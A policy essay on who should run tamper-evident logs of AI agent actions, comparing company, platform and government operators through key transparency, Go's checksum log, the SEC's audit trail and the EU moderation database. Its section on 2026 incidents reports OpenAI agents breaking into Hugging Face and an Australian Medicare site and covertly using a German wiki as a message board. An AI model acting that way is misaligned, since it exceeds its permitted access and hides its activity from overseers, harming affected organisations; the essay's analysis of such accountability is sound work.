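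The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on the same day as the final blockchain guidelines, applies this ruling in ways that matter for the choice of operator. Under the draft, if the operator runs the log on the provider's behalf, the data is personal for the operator whenever it is personal for the provider. An independent operator can rely on its own inability to identify anyone, unless it is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it. The operator of a public log passes its entries to everyone, including the provider, which holds the secret values. It would therefore find it hard to argue that the commitments were anonymous while at least one potential reader could still open them.

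These rules may change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines are open for comments until 30 October 2026. The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data to fit the court's ruling. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed clear unease about the proposal in February 2026.

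### How to erase something from an append-only log

Correcting an entry in an append-only log is fairly easy, because the EDPB accepts that adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one can sometimes be enough. To erase a record, its holders can delete the record and its secret value and leave the commitment in the tree. Every proof still works, and no one can learn anything from the commitment as long as the remaining identifiers and times can't be linked to the shopper.

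But this kind of erasure also destroys evidence, and the party that deletes it may have something to hide. A provider could delete the shopper's instruction, cite a strict privacy policy, and tell her it could no longer help. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, so a log's rules could require providers to keep secret values until the deadline for disputing a payment, unless a shopper with no open dispute asked for deletion sooner. If the shopper had her own copy, she could still open the commitment after the provider deleted everything.

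Identifiers and times in the log itself need a different solution, because the EDPB applies retention limits to identifiers as well as contents. Certificate logs divide certificates by expiry date, and the operator of an agent log could likewise start a new log each year and delete the old one once the time for disputes over its entries had passed. The operator could require official mirrors to delete their copies, but not anonymous readers who had downloaded the log.

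## What happens when AI developers or agent platforms run the log themselves?

If the company behind an agent also runs the log, the shopper's records don't have to reach anyone new, because the company already has them. An independent operator can learn a good deal even from commitments. But the company may end up in a dispute with the shopper, and as log operator it would decide which evidence goes in.

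### Why companies are the obvious operators

The company running an agent can log an instruction as it arrives, before the agent acts on it, while an outside operator has to wait until someone sends the entry. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free software package that a developer can add to an agent with one line of code. The package runs inside the agent and writes a line to a log file whenever the agent uses a tool, calls an AI model, reads data or gets an approval. Each line includes a hash of the line before it, so anyone who changes an old line breaks all the hashes that follow.

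Storage would also cost a large provider very little. If its agents took a billion actions a day, a 32-byte commitment for each would take up 32 gigabytes, and the hashes that join them into a Merkle tree would add about another 32. The provider would have to keep the underlying records too, but it probably stores most of those already.

Some companies may want a log they can't secretly edit. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals". A customer's security team wants to know what an agent did with the customer's data, and a file the team can test is more convincing than the vendor's word. Kuan has a financial interest in this argument, since he plans to sell a hosted witness service. He says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the package out, so it is too early to tell how much demand for such logs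 will come from customers.

### What a company could gain by leaving entries out

A developer saves money by omitting an incident if nobody finds out. Suppose logging the incident would cost it *L* in refunds, fines and lost business. If it leaves the incident out, outsiders discover this with probability *p*, and the developer then pays *L* plus an extra penalty *P* for hiding it. Omission is cheaper on average when

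*p* × (*L* + *P*) < *L*, or *P* < *L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If outsiders discover half of all omissions, a penalty equal to the original loss removes the expected gain from hiding an incident. If they discover only one in ten, the penalty has to be nine times the loss, so the penalty for hiding a $1 million incident would have to be $9 million on top of the loss itself. Many people would refuse to hide an incident even if it saved money, but a log shouldn't depend on that. The risk is greatest when the developer holds the only record, because the chance that outsiders discover an omission is then close to zero.

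An outside witness would stop a company from deleting a day of embarrassing records and then recalculating the hashes, but it can't detect when the company never recorded an action.

A platform may also compete with the agents that use it, which gives it a reason to favor its own. An online marketplace with its own shopping agent could log that agent's entries at once and delay rivals' entries until the deadline. If retailers waited for a receipt before accepting an order, the rivals would lose sales of anything in short supply. The marketplace could also reject rivals' entries and claim to be overloaded, which is a valid reason under Certificate Transparency (CT). Under Hood's AGTP-LOG, rivals could not submit entries at all.

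The platform could also study its rivals' traffic, even if they logged only commitments, and use it to decide which services to copy. It could do all of this while keeping the log append-only, so witnesses would keep signing. These are predictions from incentives, since no industry-wide agent log exists to study, but they are a reason to make a platform publish its admission rules and how long each submitter waits.

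Companies also lose records by accident. OpenAI's audit log for business customers records events such as someone creating an access key or adding a user. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and configured one of them incorrectly, so the log began to lose events. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It found out from customers about three months later, on 19 February 2026, and fixed the problem in a little over two hours.

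The failure affected 18 types of event. OpenAI could rebuild some of the missing entries from other data, but it could not recover who carried out each action because it had not stored that anywhere else. It suggested that customers use their own records as a second source.

A count of new entries of each type might have revealed this gap, but an append-only proof would not have. OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in these counts. If the log were public, outsiders could watch them too, though they would be unlikely to notice if a company left out a single event.

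### How Cloudflare checks WhatsApp's directory

Messaging services already run logs that are supposed to expose their own misconduct, and these logs are the closest working model for a company-run agent log. When Joe messages Alice on WhatsApp, his app gets Alice's encryption key from WhatsApp. If WhatsApp or an intruder in its systems supplied a different key, they could read the messages. WhatsApp therefore keeps its users' keys in a directory that outsiders can check.

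The description of the process below draws on WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) and Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits WhatsApp's key directory.

1. Alice's phone creates a new key and sends the public part to WhatsApp, which stores it and puts a copy in a queue.
2. At regular intervals, WhatsApp moves everything in the queue into the directory's Merkle tree. Each new version of the tree is called an epoch and has its own number and root hash.
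3. WhatsApp produces a proof that the new epoch preserves the old directory's history. It posts the proof on Amazon's public storage, with settings meant to prevent anyone from changing or deleting it for five years.
4. WhatsApp signs the new root. Its app contains the public key needed to check this signature.
5. WhatsApp sends Cloudflare the epoch's number, the previous root and the new root. Cloudflare checks that the epochs are consecutive and that it has not seen a different version of this one, then adds the time and its own signature.
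6. Cloudflare downloads the updates and recalculates the change from the old tree to the new one. If the result matches, it marks the epoch as verified.

Cloudflare does the last two steps separately because recalculating the tree takes much longer than comparing roots. It can therefore sign an epoch at step 5, which rules out a second version of that epoch, before it checks at step 6 whether WhatsApp built the epoch correctly. Cloudflare sees only hashes, so it doesn't learn anyone's phone number or key.

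WhatsApp published an epoch every five minutes in 2023. By 2025 it was aiming for one every 30 seconds, according to *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi. When publishing failed, updates piled up, and the next proofs were six times their usual size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. Cloudflare resumed signing once the companies had resolved the incident. The speakers, who worked for Cloudflare and WhatsApp, reported that neither the log nor the auditor was corrupted.

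If the log became corrupted, WhatsApp planned to restore a backup, or start again from the last good state or from scratch. It would discuss the choice with the auditor, tell the public and release a new version of the app. Starting from scratch would be tolerable for a directory because people's phones still have their keys. It would be much worse for an agent log, where the old entries are the evidence, so an operator should not be able to reset one unless independent mirrors hold a full copy.

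Cloudflare's check of WhatsApp's directory is less independent than it appears, because it uses a code library from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. If that library wrongly accepted a certain kind of bad update, WhatsApp could publish one by accident and Cloudflare would approve it.

### Why Signal's app asks for three signatures

According to accounts of WhatsApp's system, the app checks WhatsApp's own signature. Users can check Cloudflare's signature themselves on a website or with a command-line tool, but few will. Signal, a smaller messaging service run by a nonprofit, has its app check the auditors' signatures automatically.

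Signal introduced the system on 11 August 2026. According to Trail of Bits, a security company that runs one of the system's three auditors, the app requires signatures from all three. Signal and Cloudflare run the other two. Each auditor has committed to signing only one continuous history. Signal could not show two people different histories for long unless every auditor signed both, so one honest auditor is enough to prevent it.

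The app accepts a version of the directory if all three auditors have signed its history within the last seven days, so it does not need a new signature for every update. Suppose the auditors sign on 1 March, and Signal then shows Alice and Bob different additions. Their apps accept both versions at first, because both extend the history the auditors signed. The auditors will sign only one of them afterwards, so by 8 March the other has no recent signatures and the app that received it displays a warning. Trail of Bits therefore says that a malicious server could keep up a split view for at most a week before warnings began.

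A shorter limit would catch a split view sooner but cause more false alarms when an auditor was offline. Users see only a warning that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", so they can't tell an attack from an outage. Messages still go through in either case. In an agent log, a one-week limit could help a bank settle a dispute later but would be too slow to stop the purchase.

Signal's own auditor gives users little protection against Signal, though it could help if an intruder took over the directory but not the auditor. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* counts only the two outside companies, which is the better count for judging independence. It also raises a concern about concentration, since Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal. For Signal, Trail of Bits could still refuse to sign if Cloudflare cooperated in a split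 view. Trail of Bits also wrote its software from scratch, so a mistake in someone else's code is less likely to affect its audits.

More companies could do this work, but Galicer and colleagues give several reasons why few have. The technology is new, the existing directories use different designs, and a directory with billions of users is expensive to check. Trail of Bits says that nobody pays it for auditing Signal and that it does so in the public interest. It can refuse to sign without losing a fee, but it could also stop whenever the work became a burden. (How to choose and pay auditors matters for any shared log and comes up again later.)

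### What carries over from messaging to agents

The signing arrangements would also work well for agent logs, because outside auditors could sign a log's checkpoints without reading its entries. WhatsApp has shown this is practical for a directory with a new version every 30 seconds, although its outages suggest auditors need plenty of spare capacity.

WhatsApp's rules for deleting old data could also be useful for agent logs. When WhatsApp deletes an old key, it replaces the data with a fixed marker and keeps the hash in the tree. Once an app finds a marker in an account's history, all the older entries must have markers too, so WhatsApp can't delete one entry and keep those before it. Under the same rule, a provider removing an instruction from March would have to remove everything older from that account, which the shopper would be more likely to notice. The log would have to group entries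 by account, with the protections for identifiers that key directories already use.

The auditors' limits also apply here. Signal's *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains that auditors can confirm that everyone sees the same directory but can't tell whether the keys in it are right. If an attacker added a false key for Alice in the proper way, the auditors would sign it. Signal relies on Alice's app to detect the false key. Her phone created her keys, so the app can compare them with the directory without asking her.

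Bob's app can also look up Alice's key again later, in case an attacker replaced it and then put the right one back. But Bob can't tell a malicious change from an ordinary one, such as Alice registering a new phone, so he has to ask her by some other means.

A shopping app could check the log for the shopper's instructions in the same way. But many people affected by an agent never give it an instruction. If a company's agent rejected someone's application for a flat, the applicant might not know that an agent was involved, let alone which company's log should contain the decision, and no app would be checking for the entry.

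A missing key also tends to cause a visible problem. If WhatsApp can't find Alice's key in the directory, Joe's app reports that automatic verification has failed. But an agent could still buy the shirt or reject the tenant without a log entry. Unless someone refuses to deal with agents that lack receipts, a missing entry has no immediate effect on the company that left it out.

Auditors would find it harder to check whether entries are true in an agent log than in a key directory. Alice's app can repeatedly check the directory against the current key on her phone. An event happens only once, so an auditor can't keep checking its entry in the same way. If a provider logs that the shopper approved the purchase, an auditor can confirm that the entry has not changed since, but would need other evidence to find out whether she approved it.

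The companies also have different incentives. Signal and WhatsApp advertise private messaging, and an honestly run key directory supports that claim and normally reveals nothing that could cost them money. An agent provider's log would contain evidence that could support refund claims, lawsuits and regulatory investigations against the provider. The key directories are therefore good evidence that a company can run a checkable log, but weaker evidence that it would keep running one when the entries could damage the company.

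### Google's log of other people's software

Google's log for Go, a programming language it developed, is closer to what an agent platform would run, because it records other people's work. Go programmers build on shared packages of code called modules, and the log, called the checksum database, lists a hash of each published version. agwa.name's *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026) explains that the standard `go` command won't install a module unless its hash is in the log. A module's author can therefore check the log for versions that someone else has published in the author's name, including any that Google might add.

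This requirement gives Google a reason to keep the log complete. If Google left out a genuine version, users could not install it in the normal way, and its author would soon hear about it. An agent platform could achieve the same effect by requiring each agent to have a receipt before it acts. The platform would then control which agents could act, just as Google could obstruct a Go module by refusing to list it.

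Outsiders monitor Google's log. A company called SSLMate runs Source Spotter, a free service that sends module authors a feed of new versions. But almost all the entries are legitimate, and an author who gets an alert for every genuine release will probably stop reading the alerts before an attack occurs.

agwa.name describes a fix released in October 2026. Whenever an author publishes a version, a small program calculates its hashes, signs them with the author's private key and sends them to Source Spotter. The feed then leaves out every version that the author has approved, so anything still on it deserves attention. An attacker who took over the author's account on a code-hosting site could publish a malicious version but could not hide it from the feed without the private key.

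The same method would suit a shopping log. The shopper's phone could sign a list of the instructions it sent, and a monitor could tell her only about actions that matched none of them. This would partly solve the problem that most shoppers won't read a log. Judging a match would be harder than checking whether a module has the approved hash, though, because a shopper may ask for "something warm for under $30" and disagree with the agent about what counts.

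Go's log detects bad versions but doesn't prevent them. Go is slow to adopt new versions automatically, so an author often has time to warn people before many of them install a malicious one. An agent's payment would rarely leave that much time for a warning.

Google's record with Go is encouraging but limited evidence about how agent platforms would run their own logs. Google would find it hard to misrepresent a public module because anyone can download it and recalculate its hash. It also has little reason to hide a stranger's software release. But outsiders can't check what happened in a private conversation between a shopper and an agent, and the platform may have a stake in the outcome.

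### What the 2026 incidents show about company-held records

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents belonged to OpenAI, which apparently hadn't made the connection either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

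Hugging Face later pieced together about 17,600 actions from its own records and from logs on a computing service that the agent had used. The company, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes these as the actions it was "able to recover". Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, likewise says that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved. The recovered logs were very detailed, but outsiders could not tell from them how much was missing. If OpenAI had numbered its agents' actions and logged a commitment to each one at the time, investigators would at least have known how many records to look for, though only for actions that passed through OpenAI's recording system.

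OpenAI also decided who could see its own records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, which are detailed records of their actions. OpenAI published a technical report and brought in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, but it set the terms of their review. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and that the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on AI companies for future access and have to consider how hard they can push.

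OpenAI was still quite frank about its mistakes in the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes its admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a team at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing facts, but Hugging Face had already made the incident public by the time OpenAI published these.

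In another case, outsiders found the evidence before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI's agents had used a quiet German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said that it considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for when to report such behaviour. It also denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet.

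The wiki served as a log that OpenAI did not control. It was not built as one, and the agents' account names were only circumstantial evidence of who ran them, but outsiders could examine the edits without asking OpenAI for access. A log run by OpenAI alone might have been more complete, but the public might still have had to wait for OpenAI to explain it.

The third case involved a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

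| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of past agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face breach. It said it had found no evidence that anyone's patient records were accessed, and that its models had done things it did not intend. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary disclosures, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. He apologised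 for the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

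This case shows the limits of comparing agent logs with key directories. Alice's app has a specific key to look up, but Services Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had been in its system. Even if OpenAI had logged a commitment to every action on 19 June, the agency would have had no reason to ask about any of them. OpenAI itself took nearly eight weeks to find the incident among what Information Age describes as billions of runs. A log of actions therefore needs someone to search it and a rule that the people affected must be told.

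Only the companies can do that search properly now. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian hearing that it had found no similar breaches of the country's government websites. That may well be right, but no outsider can confirm it from a log of commitments without Anthropic's help. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations.

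A separate log of incident reports could make delays easier to prove. A company would have to log a cryptographic commitment to each report on the day its security team opened it, and outside witnesses would sign the log's checkpoint. If OpenAI had logged a commitment on 12 August, Australia could later have confirmed the 29-day gap without relying on OpenAI's files. A company could still delay opening a report, so the log would need rules about which warnings require a report, and outside investigators would need access to the original alerts.

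Deadlines would make such a log more useful. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days in the most severe cases. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But Nolan found no US law requiring OpenAI to disclose these incidents, and The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI now says it would support mandatory reporting. Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately, and the company told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

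## What happens when a government runs the log?

A government can force companies to submit entries they would rather leave out. In the shirt case, a law could require the agent's provider to log the shopper's instruction before the agent acted, and the retailer and the payment firm to log the order. A government can also pay for the log out of taxes, so the records could outlast the companies that submitted them.

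A government can also punish false entries. If hidden incidents rarely come to light, the penalty for hiding one has to be many times what the company would lose by admitting it. Few private operators could collect that much, but a legislature can set such a penalty by law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements.

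No government, including China's, appears to have proposed a public log of agent actions in 2026. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would have companies keep the records. The EU's AI Act also leaves the records with companies, and it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months but not to publish them. The best evidence therefore comes from two systems that governments created for other purposes. One records orders on US stock markets, and only regulators can search it. The other records what online platforms remove or restrict in the EU, and anyone can read it. Neither gives outsiders the proofs that a Merkle tree would provide, so they are evidence about governments and companies more than about cryptography.

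### How US regulators follow a stock order

In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA own the company responsible for CAT and reported that the system was complete in July 2024. A FINRA subsidiary processes the data.

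The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the Consolidated Audit Trail works. Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, including when someone places, forwards, changes, cancels or executes it. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, the broker reports sending it and the exchange reports receiving it. The system joins these reports into a chain with a single identifier, so a regulator can follow the order from start to finish.

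The shirt case lacked this link between companies' records. The link should also expose many omissions, because if a broker leaves out its report, the exchange's report has nothing to connect to. An agent log could likewise match a provider's record of an order with the retailer's. But only the provider received the instruction not to buy, so if the provider left it out, no other report would go unmatched unless the shopper's phone had also reported the instruction.

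An investor suing a broker can't search the Audit Trail for evidence, because its rules limit the data to regulatory use. A public agent log would have to serve the people in a dispute as well as the government.

### Who pays for the Audit Trail

When the SEC approved the plan for the Audit Trail in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The owners' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

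Much of the increase came from the volume of data. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by that number gives about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, logging a billion agent actions a day would cost less than $600,000 a year. Fixed costs would probably make the actual cost much higher, but volume alone need not make a government log of agent activity expensive.

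The dispute over who should pay has outlasted the cost cuts. In 2023, the SEC allowed the Audit Trail's owners, the exchanges and FINRA, to pass all their costs for it to their members, mostly brokers. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in July 2025. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, the court objected that the owners could pass on all the costs while keeping control of the budget, and that the SEC had relied on outdated economic analysis. An operator that can pass on all its costs has little reason to limit them, whether or not a government ordered it to build the log.

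The SEC approved a revised arrangement on 16 March in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). Eight days later, the American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged it in the same court. Another trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), filed a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), asking to submit a brief on their side.

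In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA asks the SEC to take over the system and fund it through its own budget, blaming the current structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns. The SEC (2026) proposed much of this on 20 November. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose, and Congress would provide the money. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC offsets its congressional funding with fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors.

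This history weakens the argument that a government would pay for a log for decades. The US government required the Audit Trail but left the industry to fund it. In March, to save money, the SEC (2026) let the owners delete all data more than three years old. Three years would be enough for most disputes over a purchase such as a shirt, but perhaps not for a lawsuit over an agent's medical or financial advice. If Congress takes over the funding, it could also cut the log's money in any year's budget without altering any entries. An agent log should therefore have mirrors that don't depend on the same budget.

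### What the EU's moderation database leaves out

Under the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts something must send the decision and its reasons to a public database that the European Commission manages. No second party reports the same events. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, calls the database revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports and audits, because it gives researchers something close to raw data.

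*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. All eight platforms met the law's requirements, but most left out important optional details. A significant fraction of the data was also inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own transparency reports. The researchers partly blamed the database's structure, which did not fully suit what platforms had to report.

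Platforms can fill in a compulsory field inaccurately. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that every published statement has to specify whether the platform made the decision automatically. Yet *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports and entered none in the database. Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers", organisations with a special status under the DSA, before anyone had that status, apparently because it had confused the legal term with a programme of its own.

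*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion moderation decisions by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU from March to October 2024, and found that the initial concerns about transparency persisted. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the database with the platforms' reports after the EU had standardised reporting. All eight platforms still showed substantial inconsistencies and often failed to follow even clear formatting instructions.

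These gaps limit what researchers can learn from the database. Tessa and colleagues studied whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections in June 2024. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described the most extensive election measures in their own risk reports, but the researchers found no significant change in the decisions that platforms entered in the database. The platforms may have changed very little, or the database may have had no suitable place to record what they did, and its more than one billion entries were not enough to determine which.

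None of this proves that a platform deliberately left anything out. Different teams may prepare the two sets of figures, or platforms may interpret the law differently, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* concludes that the data alone can't establish the cause. This uncertainty also makes fines hard to rely on, because the government has to find the false entry and show that it is more than a difference of interpretation. In the meantime, the company can keep submitting entries.

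Outsiders have few ways to check an individual entry. The DSA requires a platform to give its reasons to the affected user as well as to the database, so two versions of each statement should exist. But the database must exclude personal data, so a researcher generally can't find the user to compare the two versions. *Record Sufficiency* examined 25 published statements, each from a different platform, but not the versions that users received.

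An agent log could avoid part of this problem by giving the shopper a receipt that identifies her entry. She could then compare the public record with what she remembers, while other readers would see only a commitment. People who never dealt with the agent directly, like the rejected tenant, would be least likely to benefit.

### Watching people through their agents

The Audit Trail was originally supposed to include the names behind the trades. Under the 2016 plan, the exchanges and FINRA had to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. The SEC has since removed these requirements in stages:

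- In March 2020, it exempted them from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025, it exempted them from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. FINRA's chief executive had publicly asked for a change like this a month earlier.
- In January 2026, it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the owners to delete the customer information they already had.

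Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across different brokers because the system gives each customer a code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This is similar to logging commitments and leaving the secret values with someone else, although the trades themselves remain readable. A government can therefore give up personal data and still keep a useful log, but the change can take years. The SEC dropped the names more than eight years after approving the plan.

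The change did not end the legal challenge. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a nonprofit, represents two investors and a think tank in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a 2024 lawsuit that seeks to shut down the Audit Trail. NCLA (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the system and that it violates constitutional protections against unreasonable searches, loss of property without due process, and interference with free association. It also argues that the SEC can't fix a "seize-first, search-later" scheme by adjusting it. The court had paused the case for a year at the SEC's request, and in July 2026 the SEC asked for six more months while it reconsidered the system.

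NCLA overstates some of its case. It says regulators can search the data forever, but the SEC had already allowed the owners to delete anything older than three years. Its basic objection is that the government collects everyone's records before it suspects anyone, and that objection applies whether or not the records include names and however long they are kept. A government log of readable agent records would do the same, and would be far more intrusive because people use agents for much more than trading shares.

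SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2026) calls the Audit Trail "perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*. In its April 2026 request for comments, the SEC asks how to stop a bad actor at the SEC or an exchange from using the data to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The Audit Trail already requires individual logins, records of who searched for what, and barriers between staff, but the SEC evidently isn't certain that these are enough.

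A government could also combine the log with other data it holds. Pell's *Privacy under siege* describes reporting on efforts to consolidate US government databases and how those efforts bear on the Privacy Act. Even if a log contained only codes and times, tax or border records might supply the missing names. The protection has to come from limiting what data the operator receives, because a later government can change the rules about how officials may use it.

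### Exempting the state and favouring domestic companies

Governments use agents too. If a tax authority's agent wrongly rejected someone's refund and the government ran the log, the state would hold the evidence against itself, as a developer does when it runs its own log.

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a suspect shouldn't be able to look up what a police AI agent is investigating. However, mistakes in these areas can do people serious harm.

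Cryptographic commitments would allow a narrower exception. A police force could log a commitment to each of its agent's actions at the time and keep the contents secret. A judge could later order the police to reveal the relevant contents, which they could not have rewritten in the meantime. The police could still leave an action out of the log, so the judge would need other evidence of what the agent did.

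Favouring domestic companies would be easier to disguise. An operator could process foreign companies' entries more slowly, or require them to submit readable records while letting domestic companies submit commitments. Officials could pass what they learned about a foreign company's customers or prices to its local competitors. They could also enforce the rules more strictly against foreign companies than domestic ones. Neither of the two existing systems offers a clear example, though the Audit Trail's ban on commercial use suggests that its designers recognised the value of the data. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the operator published its refusals, delays and penalties by each company's home country.

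### Capturing a log that someone else runs

A government can get these benefits without running a log by issuing orders to the log's operator. It may not even need an order, since some Ethereum relays filtered transactions without a clear legal duty to do so.

Many orders to disclose data are routine, and some are secret. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, and usually forbids the recipient from telling anyone. In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and the public learned of the order from press reports.

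A government can also demand an agent log's signing key, which it could use to sign its own checkpoints without further help from the operator. In 2013, during an investigation of one user of Lavabit, a small email company, a US court ordered the company to hand over the private encryption keys that protected all its users. Lavabit's owner shut the service down, but the court's secrecy orders prevented him from explaining why.

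The legal basis for ordering an operator to falsify a record is less certain, at least in the United States. In 2016, a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone by writing software that Apple would have had to sign as genuine. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A log operator with good lawyers might be able to resist an order to sign a false checkpoint, but would find it much harder to resist one to hand over data.

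Witnesses can help with only some of these orders, because they check a log's history and not its contents.

| What the government orders | Would honest witnesses catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose entries, or who requested them | No, because the tree doesn't change | Commitments, and proofs that readers can store with their receipts |
| Stop serving entries to certain readers | No | Mirrors in other countries |
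| Refuse a new entry | Not by default | Submitters sending a hash of each entry to witnesses as well |
| Add a false entry | No | The person it concerns, if that person checks the log |
| Remove or change an entry under a witnessed checkpoint | Yes, because no consistency proof would succeed | Readers who kept earlier checkpoints |
| Show one reader a different history | Yes, if the required groups of witnesses overlap enough | Readers comparing checkpoints |
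| Hand over the signing key | Only if someone uses it to sign a conflicting history | Splitting the key between countries |

The government orders that would harm the shopper most are probably those that witnesses would miss. A government that wanted to watch her or suppress her complaint could read her entries or refuse new ones, so it would have no reason to rewrite the log.

The witnesses also have to be out of the government's reach. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, any two quorums share at least four members, so a government that could compel four witnesses to sign two different histories could obtain a quorum for each. If four of the ten are in one country, the log's integrity depends on that country's courts refusing such an order. Whoever chooses the witnesses should consider the country where each is based as much as the organisation that runs it.

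### Whose log counts when an agent crosses borders?

Suppose an American company builds a shopping agent, runs it on servers in Ireland, and lets it order from a shop in Japan. The United States has authority over the company, Ireland over the servers, and Japan over the sale. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a US company controls abroad, so they could still demand the records if the company moved them to Ireland.

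The country where an agent's developer is based can most easily compel a full record of the agent's activity, wherever the agent acts. The country where the agent acts has the most reason to look for harm, but it may not know the agent was there. Australia did not know when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics site. An Australian log would probably not have helped, because OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the access.

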